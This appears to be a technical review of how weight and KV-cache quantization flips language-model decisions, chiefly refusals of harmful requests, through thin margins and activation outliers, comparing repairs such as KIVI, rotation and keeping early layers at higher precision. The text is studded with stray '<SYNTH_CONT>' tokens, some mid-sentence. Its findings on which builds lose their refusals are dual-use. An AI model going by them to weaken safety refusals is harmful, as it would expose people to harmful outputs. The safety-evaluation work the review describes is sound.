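Quantizing to 4 bits clearly flipped more decisions than restarting did, but the mildest 8-bit format flipped about as many as the worst restart. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M build of the 27-billion-parameter model got a net six more questions wrong, because 436 decisions got worse and about 430 got better.

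If other models behave like Cloudflare's, small differences in arithmetic between programs are unlikely to explain the large falls in refusal in Kadadekar's audit, but differences in how the programs wrap the prompt still could.

### How well the formula predicts flips

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula most directly. They measured σ as the standard deviation of the change in margin after quantization, then compared the predicted flip rate with the actual one. In 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had an original margin below 2σ. These high percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because changes larger than two standard deviations are uncommon whatever causes them.

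Predicting the rate of flips is a harder test for the formula, which predicted too many in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%. It was less consistent for language models that judge by writing "A" or "B". All the builds below used plain 4-bit rounding.

| Model | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Qwen3-0.6B | 15.73% | 12.46% |
| Reward model, Qwen3-8B | 2.95% | 1.35% |
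| Judge, Mistral-7B | 13.25% | 7.97% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.77% | 6.37% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.58% | 37.55% |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge often flipped decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ, where the formula predicts almost no flips. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge in NF4 also flipped slightly more decisions than predicted (4.79% against 4.34%).

The margin itself is a much more reliable guide to flips than the exact formula. If we pick one flipped and one unflipped decision at random from the reward-model tests, the flipped one has the smaller margin about 93% of the time. Assuming a normal distribution does not improve that ranking. Shewale and colleagues estimated how many decisions would flip on similar data more accurately by counting flips in a sample of 200 pairs, with a typical error of 0.99 points, compared with 2.35 for the formula.

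In the same study, smaller models were more exposed. In NF4, 24.9% of the smallest Qwen3 reward model's decisions had margins below 2σ, compared with 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Chat models may follow the same pattern. If they do, results from the small models in refusal audits would be a poor guide to how larger models behave.

The closest test for refusal is Razan and Shivam's *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (2026). According to the summary in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, they measured margins at the first token of the reply and compared real 4-bit rounding with random noise in the weights. As expected, the refusals that broke were the ones with the smallest margins in the original model. But the noise model predicted too few flips, so real rounding error seems to affect refusal in a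 way that their random noise does not.

### Noise or shrinking margins?

In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose instead that quantization systematically shrinks margins. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland's summary, the shrinkage is roughly linear and predicts flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Wu and colleagues also find that some kinds of decision are affected more than others, so refusal could be unusually fragile.

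We can put both accounts into one equation,

m′ = cm + b + ε,

where m′ is the margin after quantization. A value of c below 1 shrinks every margin, and b moves them all in the same direction. Shrinkage alone never flips a decision, since multiplying m by a positive number doesn't change its sign. But it makes the noise more effective. With c = 0.8, a refusal whose margin was 3σ flips with probability 0.82%, six times as often as before.

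An offset b makes flips more likely in one direction than the other. If b = −0.5σ, a refusal with a margin of σ flips 31% of the time, while an equally close decision to answer flips 7% of the time. Without the offset, both would flip 16% of the time. An offset can therefore change the refusal rate even when a model refuses half the prompts and answers the other half.

The evidence for shrinkage is mixed. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, found that direct 4-bit quantization noticeably narrowed the gap between the two highest logits on two benchmarks, counting only questions that the quantized and unquantized versions all answered correctly. Shewale and colleagues found that plain 4-bit rounding shrank the margins of their smallest reward model by about 41%, but allowing for shrinkage and an offset improved their predictions on new data in only 17 of 30 cases. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan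 and Tiwari, 2026) found an offset but no shrinkage in a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options.

Felicio looked at the positions where the original model was least sure of the next token, and found that compression pushed margins down about as often as up (50.4% of the time). Margins could still shrink elsewhere. If compression multiplies margins by c = 0.8, a margin of 0.1 falls by only 0.02, which noise would easily hide, while a margin of 5 falls by 1. Both accounts could be right, with shrinkage making more margins small enough for noise to decide the outcome.

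Symmetric noise does not easily explain one result on refusal. When 4-bit rounding made Llama-3.2-3B fulfil fewer jailbreak requests, its decision changed on 67 of 400 prompts, and 54 of those changes were from answering to refusing. The original model had answered 45% of the prompts, so many decisions could have changed in either direction. Zero-mean noise would produce such an uneven split only if the decisions to answer had much smaller margins than the refusals. An offset towards refusal is a simpler explanation.

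### Clear refusals can survive at one bit

Refusal as a whole need not be fragile, because a refusal with a wide margin should survive a lot of noise. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found one model where this seems to be the case. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, refused 98% of directly harmful requests in every quantized build, including one with 1.13 bits per weight. That build did lose general ability, as its score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.952 to 0.877.

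Few flips can be hiding behind that steady 98%. Only 2% of the requests got an answer, so at most 2% could have switched from an answer to a refusal, and no more than that could have switched the other way without lowering the rate. If all the refusals had the same margin, it would have to be at least 2σ. (The one-bit build belongs to a line of models designed for very low precision, and ordinary rounding would probably do more damage. But refusal was also 98% in a more conventional build at 2.79 bits.)

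The same model avoided stereotypes much less reliably when it wrote freely. In Ferrara's multilingual test of open-ended questions, an independent judge found a stereotype in 23.8% of the answers at 4 bits and 26.6% at one bit. These rates are nearly flat, so they don't show that avoiding stereotypes needs more bits than refusing. Another judge found a steady rise, from 4.2% to 7.8%, but Ferrara treats any effect of compression as provisional.

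The margin account therefore predicts that quantization is most likely to change responses to borderline prompts. Hua and colleagues found that uncertain responses in tests of social bias were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that call software tools. Quantized versions mostly repeated mistakes that the original sometimes made, and only 0.18% of their failures were new. If refusal works the same way, the harmful requests that a quantized model starts answering should mostly be ones that the original occasionally answered over repeated attempts.

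This would help explain why audits disagree, since a set of jailbreaks may contain many more borderline cases than a set of blunt requests for bomb recipes. The explanation fits Kadadekar's Llama-3.2-3B builds less easily. If all the model's refusals had the same margin, losing one in five would imply a margin of only 0.84σ, and we can't tell whether the margins were that small without measuring them.

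Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146* comes closest to checking this. It measures how uncertain 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were about their first token. That uncertainty had almost no correlation with the loss of refusal (0.08). AWQ increased it and GPTQ reduced it, yet both methods produced builds that refused much less. But this measure could easily miss a thin margin between refusing and answering, because a model whose probability is split between "Sorry" and "I can't" is uncertain about its first token but not about refusing.

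## What are activation outliers, and how do they enlarge rounding error?

Whether a decision flips depends on both its margin and how much noise quantization adds. Activation outliers, which are activations far larger than the rest, can greatly increase that noise. Some occur in outlier channels, whose values are large for nearly every token. Others are massive activations, which are enormous single values that appear at only a few tokens.

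### Outlier channels and massive activations

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) showed how much outlier channels matter when running large language models in 8 bits. Standard 8-bit methods did more damage as models grew beyond a few billion parameters. The paper defined an outlier channel as one whose magnitude reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. Such channels appeared in only some layers of smaller models, but at about 6.7 billion parameters they appeared in every layer and affected 75% of token positions.

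A model of that size produced about 150,000 outlier values per sequence, all in six channels. A quantizer can't discard them, because setting those channels to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

Massive activations are rarer and larger than other activation outliers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines them as values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values were massive. They were always in the same two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Neither channel was among the model's ten outlier channels as Dettmers and colleagues define them.

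Massive activations barely change from one prompt to another. When Sun and colleagues set the four in Llama-2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity became too large to compute. Setting them to their average values instead made almost no difference, so the model evidently uses them as constants.

### Outliers in current models

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. Twenty had massive activations by Sun and colleagues' definition. The largest activation in each model ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

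Larger models usually had higher peaks than smaller ones in the same family, but peaks varied much more between families. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. This comparison covers only two pairs, and the models in each pair may also have been trained differently.

In the Qwen2.5 family, at least, a chat model mostly inherits its outliers from the base model. The peak was 7,968 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With post-training, it rose from 13,248 to 13,312 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 30,848 to 22,144 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

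### Why models develop outliers

The leading explanation for massive activations involves attention. When an attention head compares the current token with earlier ones, it gives token i the weight

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …),

where sᵢ is the score from the comparison. The weights always sum to 1, even if no earlier token is relevant. A head can get around this by putting nearly all the weight on a token that carries little information, known as an attention sink. Suppose the first token scores 10 and 999 others score 0. The first token then gets 22,026/(22,026 + 999), or about 96% of the weight. If its value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing to the model's output.

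According to Chen and colleagues, Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023 that outliers arise because attention heads need a way to do nothing. Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations once they appear. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. Sun and colleagues also trained models with extra key and value vectors that could act as constants, and these models did not develop massive activations. This experiment is stronger evidence than the attention patterns because it changes the proposed cause.

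Attention may not be the only cause. Chen and colleagues describe later work that found massive activations and attention sinks tend to occur together but can be separated. They also cite evidence that optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, contribute to extreme activations.

The model's design may matter too. Most language models have residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running vector called the residual stream, so a large value can persist through many layers. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), models without these connections kept their accuracy when their activations had few bits, while models with them lost much more accuracy, especially after training with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

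### When one large value sets the step

Suppose an activation vector contains one value of 60 and the rest lie between −1 and 1. Dettmers and colleagues' formula for 8-bit rounding divides the largest value by 127 to set the step between rounded values, which here is 60/127, or about 0.47. Each small value is rounded to −0.94, −0.47, 0, 0.47 or 0.94, so 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.47. At 4 bits, the same formula gives a step of 60/7, or about 8.6, and every small value becomes zero.

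| Scale for the small values | Bits | Step | Available levels from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the 60 | 8 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Shared with the 60 | 4 | 8.6 | 1 |
| Separate | 8 | 0.0079 | 255 |
| Separate | 4 | 0.14 | 15 |

Giving each token its own scale keeps a massive activation in one token from making the rounding coarser for the others. Outlier channels remain a problem because nearly every token has a large value in them, and fast hardware can't use a separate scale for each channel.

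Massive activations can enlarge rounding error much more than the 60 in this example. If the Llama-2-7B layer with a peak of 2,622 had a single 8-bit scale, the step would be about 21, and all but about 100 of the layer's roughly 40,000 activations would round to zero.

Chen and colleagues compared the energy of activations with the energy of their 8-bit rounding error in eight models, at the layer with the highest peak in each. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had the lowest peak, the ratio was 29.1 decibels, meaning the activations had about 800 times as much energy as the error. In most models with medium or high peaks, the ratio was 10 to 14 decibels, or only 10 to 25 times as much energy.

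Excluding the most extreme 0.1% of values from the range made the step finer but increased the total error. Most of those models then scored only 0.2 to 0.4 decibels, meaning the error had nearly as much energy as the activations. Two Qwen3.5 models with fairly low peaks also did much worse than Qwen3.5-0.8B, so the peak alone doesn't determine the error.

### Rounding activations versus rounding weights

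Outliers enlarge the rounding step only when the quantizer rounds activations. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.97 between the error in each layer and the variance of magnitudes across its channels, after excluding four modules that didn't fit the trend.

In weight-only quantization, the step size depends on the weights, so an activation outlier can't enlarge it. The outlier still adds error to the output, because it multiplies the rounding errors in the weights applied to it.

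We can use the earlier formula, (Δ²/12)(x₁² + x₂² + …), to calculate how much one outlier adds to the noise. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, with one value of 60 and the others spread evenly from −1 to 1. The squares of the small values average 1/3 and add up to 1,365, while the outlier's square is 3,600. The outlier therefore causes 73% of the noise variance in the output.

*DecDEC* (2024) shows this effect in 3-bit and 4-bit AWQ builds of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Correcting weight errors first in the channels with the largest activations reduced the error rapidly, while correcting channels in random order reduced it much more slowly.

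Two builds with equally large weight errors can therefore have different output errors. *QAM-W* (2026) compares the two kinds of error in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Under GPTQ, the output error was typically about 1.8 times smaller than expected from the weight error, because the weight errors mostly affected directions in which the activations were small. Under AWQ, the output error was usually about as large as expected, but in one layer it was 5.5 times larger.

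In the refusal audits, Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds round only the weights, so a wider rounding step for activations can't explain their losses. It could have affected Xu and colleagues' results, because they rounded the stored keys and values.

Even a large internal error may have little effect on the final output. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that plain 4-bit rounding of Qwen3-32B's weights lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.43 points on six benchmarks, despite a large discrepancy inside the model.

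### How quantizers deal with outliers

One remedy is to keep the outliers at higher precision. Dettmers and colleagues multiplied the outlier channels in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits, then added the results. Models with up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven outlier channels, so keeping them at 16 bits took about 0.1% more memory. The table gives each version's perplexity on web text.

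| Parameters | Full precision | 8-bit, one scale per tensor | 8-bit, finer scales | Finer scales, outlier channels in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

With one scale per tensor, the largest model predicted text worse than the model half its size. Finer scales recovered less than half of the lost performance, and keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits recovered the rest. The smallest model also did badly with simple rounding, so the damage doesn't just increase with model size.

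Xiao and colleagues' SmoothQuant method moves some of an outlier's size into the weights. It divides an activation channel by a factor s and multiplies the matching weights by s. The product doesn't change, because (x/s)(sw) = xw. If s is 8, an activation of 60 becomes 7.5 and the 8-bit step falls from 0.47 to 0.06. Values between −1 and 1 can then round to 35 levels instead of five.

The matching weights become eight times larger, which does no harm if they are still smaller than the largest weight that shares their scale. Otherwise the step for the weights grows. (AWQ uses the same exchange to protect the weights, since it doesn't round the activations.)

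QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the activation vector so that no single channel holds the outlier. If R is a rotation matrix, then

Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx),

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The quantizer rounds WRᵀ and Rx instead of W and x. For example, one such transformation turns (60, 1, −1, 0.5) into (30.25, 28.75, 30.75, 30.25). The vector has the same length as before, but its largest value is about half as big.

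The benefit grows with the number of channels. In a vector of 4,096 values, a rotation that spreads the outlier of 60 evenly adds 60/64, or 0.94, to each channel's magnitude. The largest value after rotation would typically be about 3, so the 4-bit step would fall from 8.6 to about 0.43. QuaRot uses fixed rotations of this kind, while SpinQuant learns its rotations.

Rotation helps less if the outlier is very large. A value of 2,622 would still contribute about 41 to every channel, and the 4-bit step would be close to 6, far too coarse for ordinary values near 0.2. *PhaseQuant* (2026) identifies sensitive layers from the behavior of their residual streams, then uses 8 bits for their activations and 4 bits for the rest.

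### Why some inputs suffer more

Rounding does more damage on some inputs than on others, even within the same quantized model. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 3-bit and 4-bit weight-only versions of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much quantization raised the log loss on each of 10,000 web documents.

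Different quantizers did the most damage to many of the same documents. Across 50 pairs of builds, the average correlation between their errors was 0.82. *SPEAR* (2026) finds a related pattern in three Llama models, where GPTQ and AWQ lowered the average error but hardly reduced how much it varied between inputs.

Surprisingly, the worst-affected documents had fewer and weaker outliers in the residual stream. Chang and colleagues trace this to RMSNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector before the next matrix multiplication:

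RMSNorm(z) = (z / RMS(z)) ⊙ γ.

RMS(z) is the square root of the average squared value, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own learned weight in γ. An outlier raises RMS(z), which shrinks the other channels. In the last few layers, the largest outliers often have the smallest weights in γ, so γ shrinks them too.

In the invented vector of 4,096 values, the RMS is 1.10 with the outlier of 60 and 0.58 without it. If γ removes the outlier channel, the other values end up 1.9 times as large after normalization in the vector that had no outlier, and the noise from errors in the next layer's weights is larger by the same factor. This is consistent with the finding that large activations amplify weight errors, because the amplification depends on the activations' size after normalization.

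The errors also build up from layer to layer. On the worst-affected tenth of documents, 3-bit quantization raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 5.62 to 11.02. When Chang and colleagues tried restoring parts of the model's upper half, they focused on the gates, which control how much of each signal passes through a layer's feed-forward network. Giving the gates the original model's inputs reduced perplexity to 6.53, but restoring the gates' weights to 16 bits reduced it only to 10.45. Most of the damage therefore came from noise already in the activations reaching the gates.

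The worst-affected documents were not unusual, and text that the original model predicted poorly tended to be affected less. If the same holds for harmful requests, their rarity in training data would not by itself make refusal fragile. But Chang and colleagues measured only text prediction and factual recall, so their results don't show which prompts a quantized model stops refusing.

### Outliers in attention keys

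*HiFA4* tests whether reducing outliers in the keys also reduces flips. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, one channel of the keys grows from about 1 to 155 during normalization, largely because the model multiplies it by a weight of about 34, compared with an average of 2.87 for that channel across all layers. The weight is the same for every token, so the outlier appears in the same channel whatever the prompt.

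HiFA4 uses the same kind of rescaling as SmoothQuant, but applies it to keys and queries, the vectors that the model compares to get attention scores. It divides a channel of the keys by a factor and multiplies the same channel of the queries by that factor, which leaves the scores unchanged before rounding.

HiFA4 also subtracts each query's average value before rounding and restores its effect afterwards at higher precision. It calculates the sum of the attention weights from their rounded values, so that the weights and their total match. The table gives the number of answers that differed from the 16-bit model's.

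| 4-bit attention in Qwen3-8B | MMLU (14,042 questions) | TruthfulQA (817 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 2,283 | 122 |
| Query averages removed | 1,595 | 89 |
| Key outliers also reduced | 1,279 | 50 |
| All three changes | 1,146 | 52 |

Reducing the key outliers removed another 20% of the flips on MMLU and 44% on TruthfulQA. This is good evidence that they caused some of the flips, although removing the query averages helped more on MMLU. TruthfulQA accuracy was 70.4% at 16 bits and 70.5% with uncorrected 4-bit attention, even though 15% of the answers had changed.

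Both tests were multiple-choice, and the benefit depended on the model. HiFA4 reduced the keys' outliers in only two of the five models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the outliers were less concentrated, the same adjustment didn't reduce flips at any strength tested. In the three models without that adjustment, the other two changes still cut the number of right answers that became wrong by 39% to 52%, so flips also had causes other than outliers in the keys.

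## Do activation outliers explain the loss of refusal?

Xu and colleagues tested the link between outliers and refusal by rounding the KV cache in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, while leaving the weights at 16 bits. Their results are good evidence that outliers cause much of the damage when many channels share a scale. There is much less evidence that the damage is greater for refusal than for other abilities.

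### How many refusals disappeared

As each model ran, Xu and colleagues rounded every layer's keys and values, converted them back to 16 bits and passed them to the attention step. They gave each token its own scale when measuring the overall loss, but mostly used one scale per layer to look for the cause. Using one scale per layer maximizes the effect of outliers.

The table gives some of the results on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The last column is the share of a model's original refusals that became answers. Perplexity is given as a multiple of the unquantized model's.

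| Model | Bits | Perplexity | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 1.03× | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 1.26× | 91.9% | 74.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 4.8× | 93.1% | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 9.1× | 93.8% | 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 335× | 99.0% | 8.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 6,900× | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% |

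Mistral-7B is the study's leading example of a silent failure, but its refusal rate barely changed. Before quantization, it refused 328 of 520 requests, and afterward it answered 50 of those 328. Since its refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, or about six requests, it must also have started refusing about 44 requests that it used to answer. At 3 bits, it answered 56 of the requests it had originally refused, but its overall refusal rate rose slightly.

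Mistral seems to have been close to the boundary between refusing and answering on many requests. A system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests cut its loss of refusal at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%. Without that prompt, only 4 of the 50 new answers differed from the original reply at the first token, and 37 diverged between the second and tenth.

Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of weakened refusal. Its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by 26%. Xu and colleagues also tested it on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look unsafe. Yi wrongly refused 2.0% of the safe requests both before and after rounding, but after rounding it refused 23.5% fewer of the unsafe ones. A model that could no longer write coherently would probably not have kept its false refusal rate so low.

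Perplexity can also rise sharply without a loss of refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, it nearly quintupled, but the model refused slightly more often than before.

### Qwen's collapse was neither silent nor specific to safety

Qwen-2.5-7B lost more refusals at 4 bits than any other model, but nobody checking its quality could have missed the problem. Its perplexity rose from 6.52 to 1,803 at 6 bits and 44,985 at 4 bits. (Qwen-2.5-72B, from the same family, lost only 0.2% of its refusals at 4 bits.)

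Qwen also became much worse at following ordinary instructions. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, the 4-bit cache made it fail 78.5% of the prompts it had passed. Its instruction following degraded before its refusals did. At 8 bits, it failed 23.1% of the IFEval prompts it had passed but lost only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals.

The XSTest results suggest that the 4-bit model could no longer tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The judge counted 97.2% of its replies to safe requests as refusals, up from 4.8%. Yet the model, which had refused 91% of unsafe requests, lost 60.4% of those refusals. It therefore refused at most 45% of unsafe requests after rounding, even if it now refused every one it used to answer.

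A model is unlikely to refuse safe requests twice as often as unsafe ones. It's more likely that many replies were broken and that the judge labeled them differently depending on the request. But the AdvBench answers can't all have been nonsense, because two people who rated a sample of replies from four models were told to count nonsense as refusal, and their ratings still gave an estimate of 90.5% for Qwen's loss of refusal.

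At 2 bits, all eleven models refused 48% to 99% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 17% originally, and lost 31% to 83% of their refusals of unsafe requests. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, which fits the results better than a simple weakening of refusal.

Some of the extra refusals may be errors by the judge. Xu and colleagues examined 16 requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered when they rounded only the keys to 3 bits, but apparently refused when they rounded the values as well. The answers averaged 1,137 characters and the supposed refusals 76. The short replies were also much less predictable under the original model, so Xu and colleagues concluded that they were garbled text. Genuine refusals can be that short, but they should have been highly predictable under the original model.

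Qwen also lost refusals when Xu and colleagues ran it in vLLM, ordinary software for serving models to many users, with the cache in FP8. It lost 30 of 99 with E5M2, a variant with only two bits for a number's digits, and 7 of 99 with the more precise E4M3. The researchers did not report perplexity for these runs, but other abilities probably declined too, given the IFEval result at 8 bits.

### Which layers, and keys or values

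To locate the damage, Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits, with a single scale for the layer. Rounding only the first of Qwen's 28 layers removed 82.9% of its AdvBench refusals. Rounding only the last removed 56.3%, and rounding any other single layer removed at most 1.6%. When each token had its own scale, rounding the last layer removed no refusals, so the damage there came from sharing one scale across tokens. Rounding the first layer with separate scales removed even more refusals than before, 96.9%.

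In Mistral-7B, the loss of refusals was spread across many layers. Eleven of its 32 layers each removed more than 10% of refusals, and the worst removed 22.3%. Xu and colleagues describe safety as "concentrated" in models like Qwen and "distributed" in models like Mistral.

Keeping Qwen's first layer at 16 bits and the rest at 4 cut the loss of refusal from 90.3% to 5.4%. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits cut it to 1.9% but made the cache 7% larger. This shows that errors in the first layer cause the collapse, but not that the layer contains anything specific to safety, because every later layer depends on its output and the model's general language ability collapsed too. Xu and colleagues don't report perplexity for the repaired model, so it is unclear whether that ability also recovered.

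The effects of separate layers also aren't simply additive. Protecting Qwen's first four layers resulted in a loss of 5.8%, compared with 0.6% for protecting three. On a smaller set of 63 prompts, rounding Mistral's first four layers to 3 bits removed 81.6% of refusals, while rounding all 32 removed 60.5%.

In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou attribute the difference between concentrated and distributed models to post-training rather than architecture. Comparing the eleven models can't confirm this, because they differ in their base models as well as their post-training. Qwen's weakness may predate its safety tuning, since models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly inherit their outliers from the base model. A proper test would apply different post-training to the same base model.

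Rounding the keys did more damage than rounding the values in most models. The table gives the share of AdvBench refusals lost at 4 bits.

| Model | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92.2% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.6% | 8.8% | 15.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.9% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 4.8% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.2% | 3.4% | 4.8% |

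Xu and colleagues calculate that keys account for 76% to 102% of the damage in eight of nine models. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral-Small, that calculation is based on four or fewer lost refusals. The pattern is clearest in Qwen, where the values contribute very little to the damage.

Outliers could explain why keys are so sensitive to rounding, because the squared rounding error was 4 to 87 times larger in the keys than in the values. Key errors also pass through an exponential when the model computes attention weights. If an error raises one token's score by 1, that token's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of 2.7. But Mistral and Mixtral still lost many refusals when only the values were rounded, and outliers in the keys can't explain those losses.

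### Per-Channel Reduction

Xu and colleagues' measure of how much a shared scale harms refusal is called Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR. They first find the layer where rounding removes the most refusals. They then round that layer twice, once with a single scale and once with a separate scale for each channel, and calculate

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with one scale).

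PCR is the share of lost refusals that separate scales prevent. On AdvBench, rounding Qwen's first layer removed 427 refusals with one scale and 110 with separate scales, so the layer's PCR was 1 − 110/427, or 74%.

A related formula predicts how much separate scales should reduce the rounding error. Let R_c be the range of channel c, from its smallest value to its largest, and let R be the largest range in the layer. With b bits and one shared scale, the step size is R/(2^b − 1), and the usual Δ²/12 approximation gives every channel a mean squared error of

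R² / (12(2^b − 1)²).

A channel with its own scale has R_c² in place of R². If S is the set of channels that refusal depends on, dividing their average error with separate scales by their error with a shared scale cancels everything except the ranges. The proportional reduction in error is therefore

1 − mean(R_S²)/R²,

where R_S stands for the ranges of the channels in S. Suppose the largest range in a layer is 60 and refusal depends on four channels.

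| Ranges of the four channels | Mean squared range | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 6 | 16.25 | 99.5% |
| 3, 3, 3, 60 | 906.75 | 74.8% |
| 54, 57, 60, 60 | 3,341.25 | 7.2% |

The formula is only approximate at low precision. With 3 bits and a range of 60, the shared step is 8.6, so a channel that varies between −1 and 1 rounds entirely to zero. Its error then equals its own values, with a mean square of about 0.33, whereas the formula gives 6.1. Separate scales would still remove 98% of this error, so the conclusion holds for channels with small values.

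Xu and colleagues use PCR to describe three ways in which refusal can fail:

- In "outlier-crushes-safety", refusal depends on ordinary channels, and outliers make the shared step too coarse for them. PCR is high, so finer scales should help.
- In "outlier-as-safety", refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves. PCR is low, and the remedy is to keep the critical layers at 16 bits.
- In "multi-layer dilution", many layers each contribute to the loss, so repairing one of them isn't enough.

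None of the models had a PCR below 30%, the threshold for outlier-as-safety, so that failure mode remains a theoretical possibility in this study. The lowest PCR was 40%, for Mixtral-8x7B on the 63-prompt set.

The classification of Qwen also depends on the sample. Its PCR was 54.5% on the smaller set and 74.2% on AdvBench, while Mistral's fell from 76.9% to about 70%, which reversed their order. The published decision rules prescribe scales shared by groups of 64 channels when PCR is above 70% and no more than three layers are badly affected. Qwen meets both conditions on AdvBench, but those scales reduced its loss of refusal only from 90.3% to 88.2%, and the repair chosen from the smaller, noisier sample worked better.

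### Does refusal depend on the outlier channels?

Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what happens when refusal depends on outlier channels. When they introduce PCR, they say the shared step already resolves those channels well because it suits their large ranges. In their conclusion, they say shared scales crush the safety features in those channels. The formula supports the first account. A channel whose range is close to R spans nearly all the available levels, so a separate scale can hardly improve its resolution.

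They also rounded selected channels in Qwen's first layer to 3 bits and left the others at 16. The results suggest that most of the damage passes through channels that aren't outliers.

| Channels rounded | AdvBench refusals lost |
|---|---|
| All, one scale | 82.9% |
| Largest 5% (the outliers) | 16.1% |
| All except the outliers | 75.1% |
| Smallest half | 0.0% |
| Random half | 49.3% |
| Random 5% | 0.0% |

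These results are hard to square with the description of Qwen as a model whose refusal overlaps its outliers. Rounding the smallest half of the channels did no harm, so the important ones seem to be fairly large without being in the top 5%. (In Mistral, too, rounding the ordinary channels did more damage than rounding the outliers, by 15.2% to 6.1%.)

How strongly the table supports outliers as the cause depends on how the experiment set the rounding step. If the outliers still determined the step when only the other channels were rounded, they could have caused the 75.1% loss by making the step too coarse. If the step was set using only the channels being rounded, those channels were sensitive to rounding even without outliers making the step coarser.

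### What the repairs show

Changing the scales tests the outlier explanation more directly than looking for overlap does, because it limits how far an outlier's influence can spread. The table compares four repairs by the share of AdvBench refusals still lost. KIVI is an existing cache quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale and puts the values in groups of 32. The rotation is the fixed kind that QuaRot uses.

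| Repair | Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | Mistral-7B, 4 bits | Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 15.2% | 90.3% |
| One scale per 64 channels | 2.7% | 7.3% | 88.2% |
| KIVI | 2.9% | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Rotation | 0.0% | 10.7% | 78.6% |
| First two layers at 16 bits | 79.2% | 10.4% | 1.9% |

The evidence that outliers explain the loss of refusal is clearest in Gemma, where all three methods that limit the reach of outliers prevented nearly all of the loss without adding bits to the stored values. In Mistral, about half of the loss or more remained after every repair, so something besides outliers probably contributed.

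Qwen's results make sense if its keys contain very large outliers. Such an outlier would still make the rounding step coarse for its whole group of 64 channels, and rotation would spread it over every channel. Only a separate scale for each channel, as in KIVI, would confine its effect to one channel. This would explain why KIVI worked much better than the other two methods, without assuming that refusal depends on the outlier channels.

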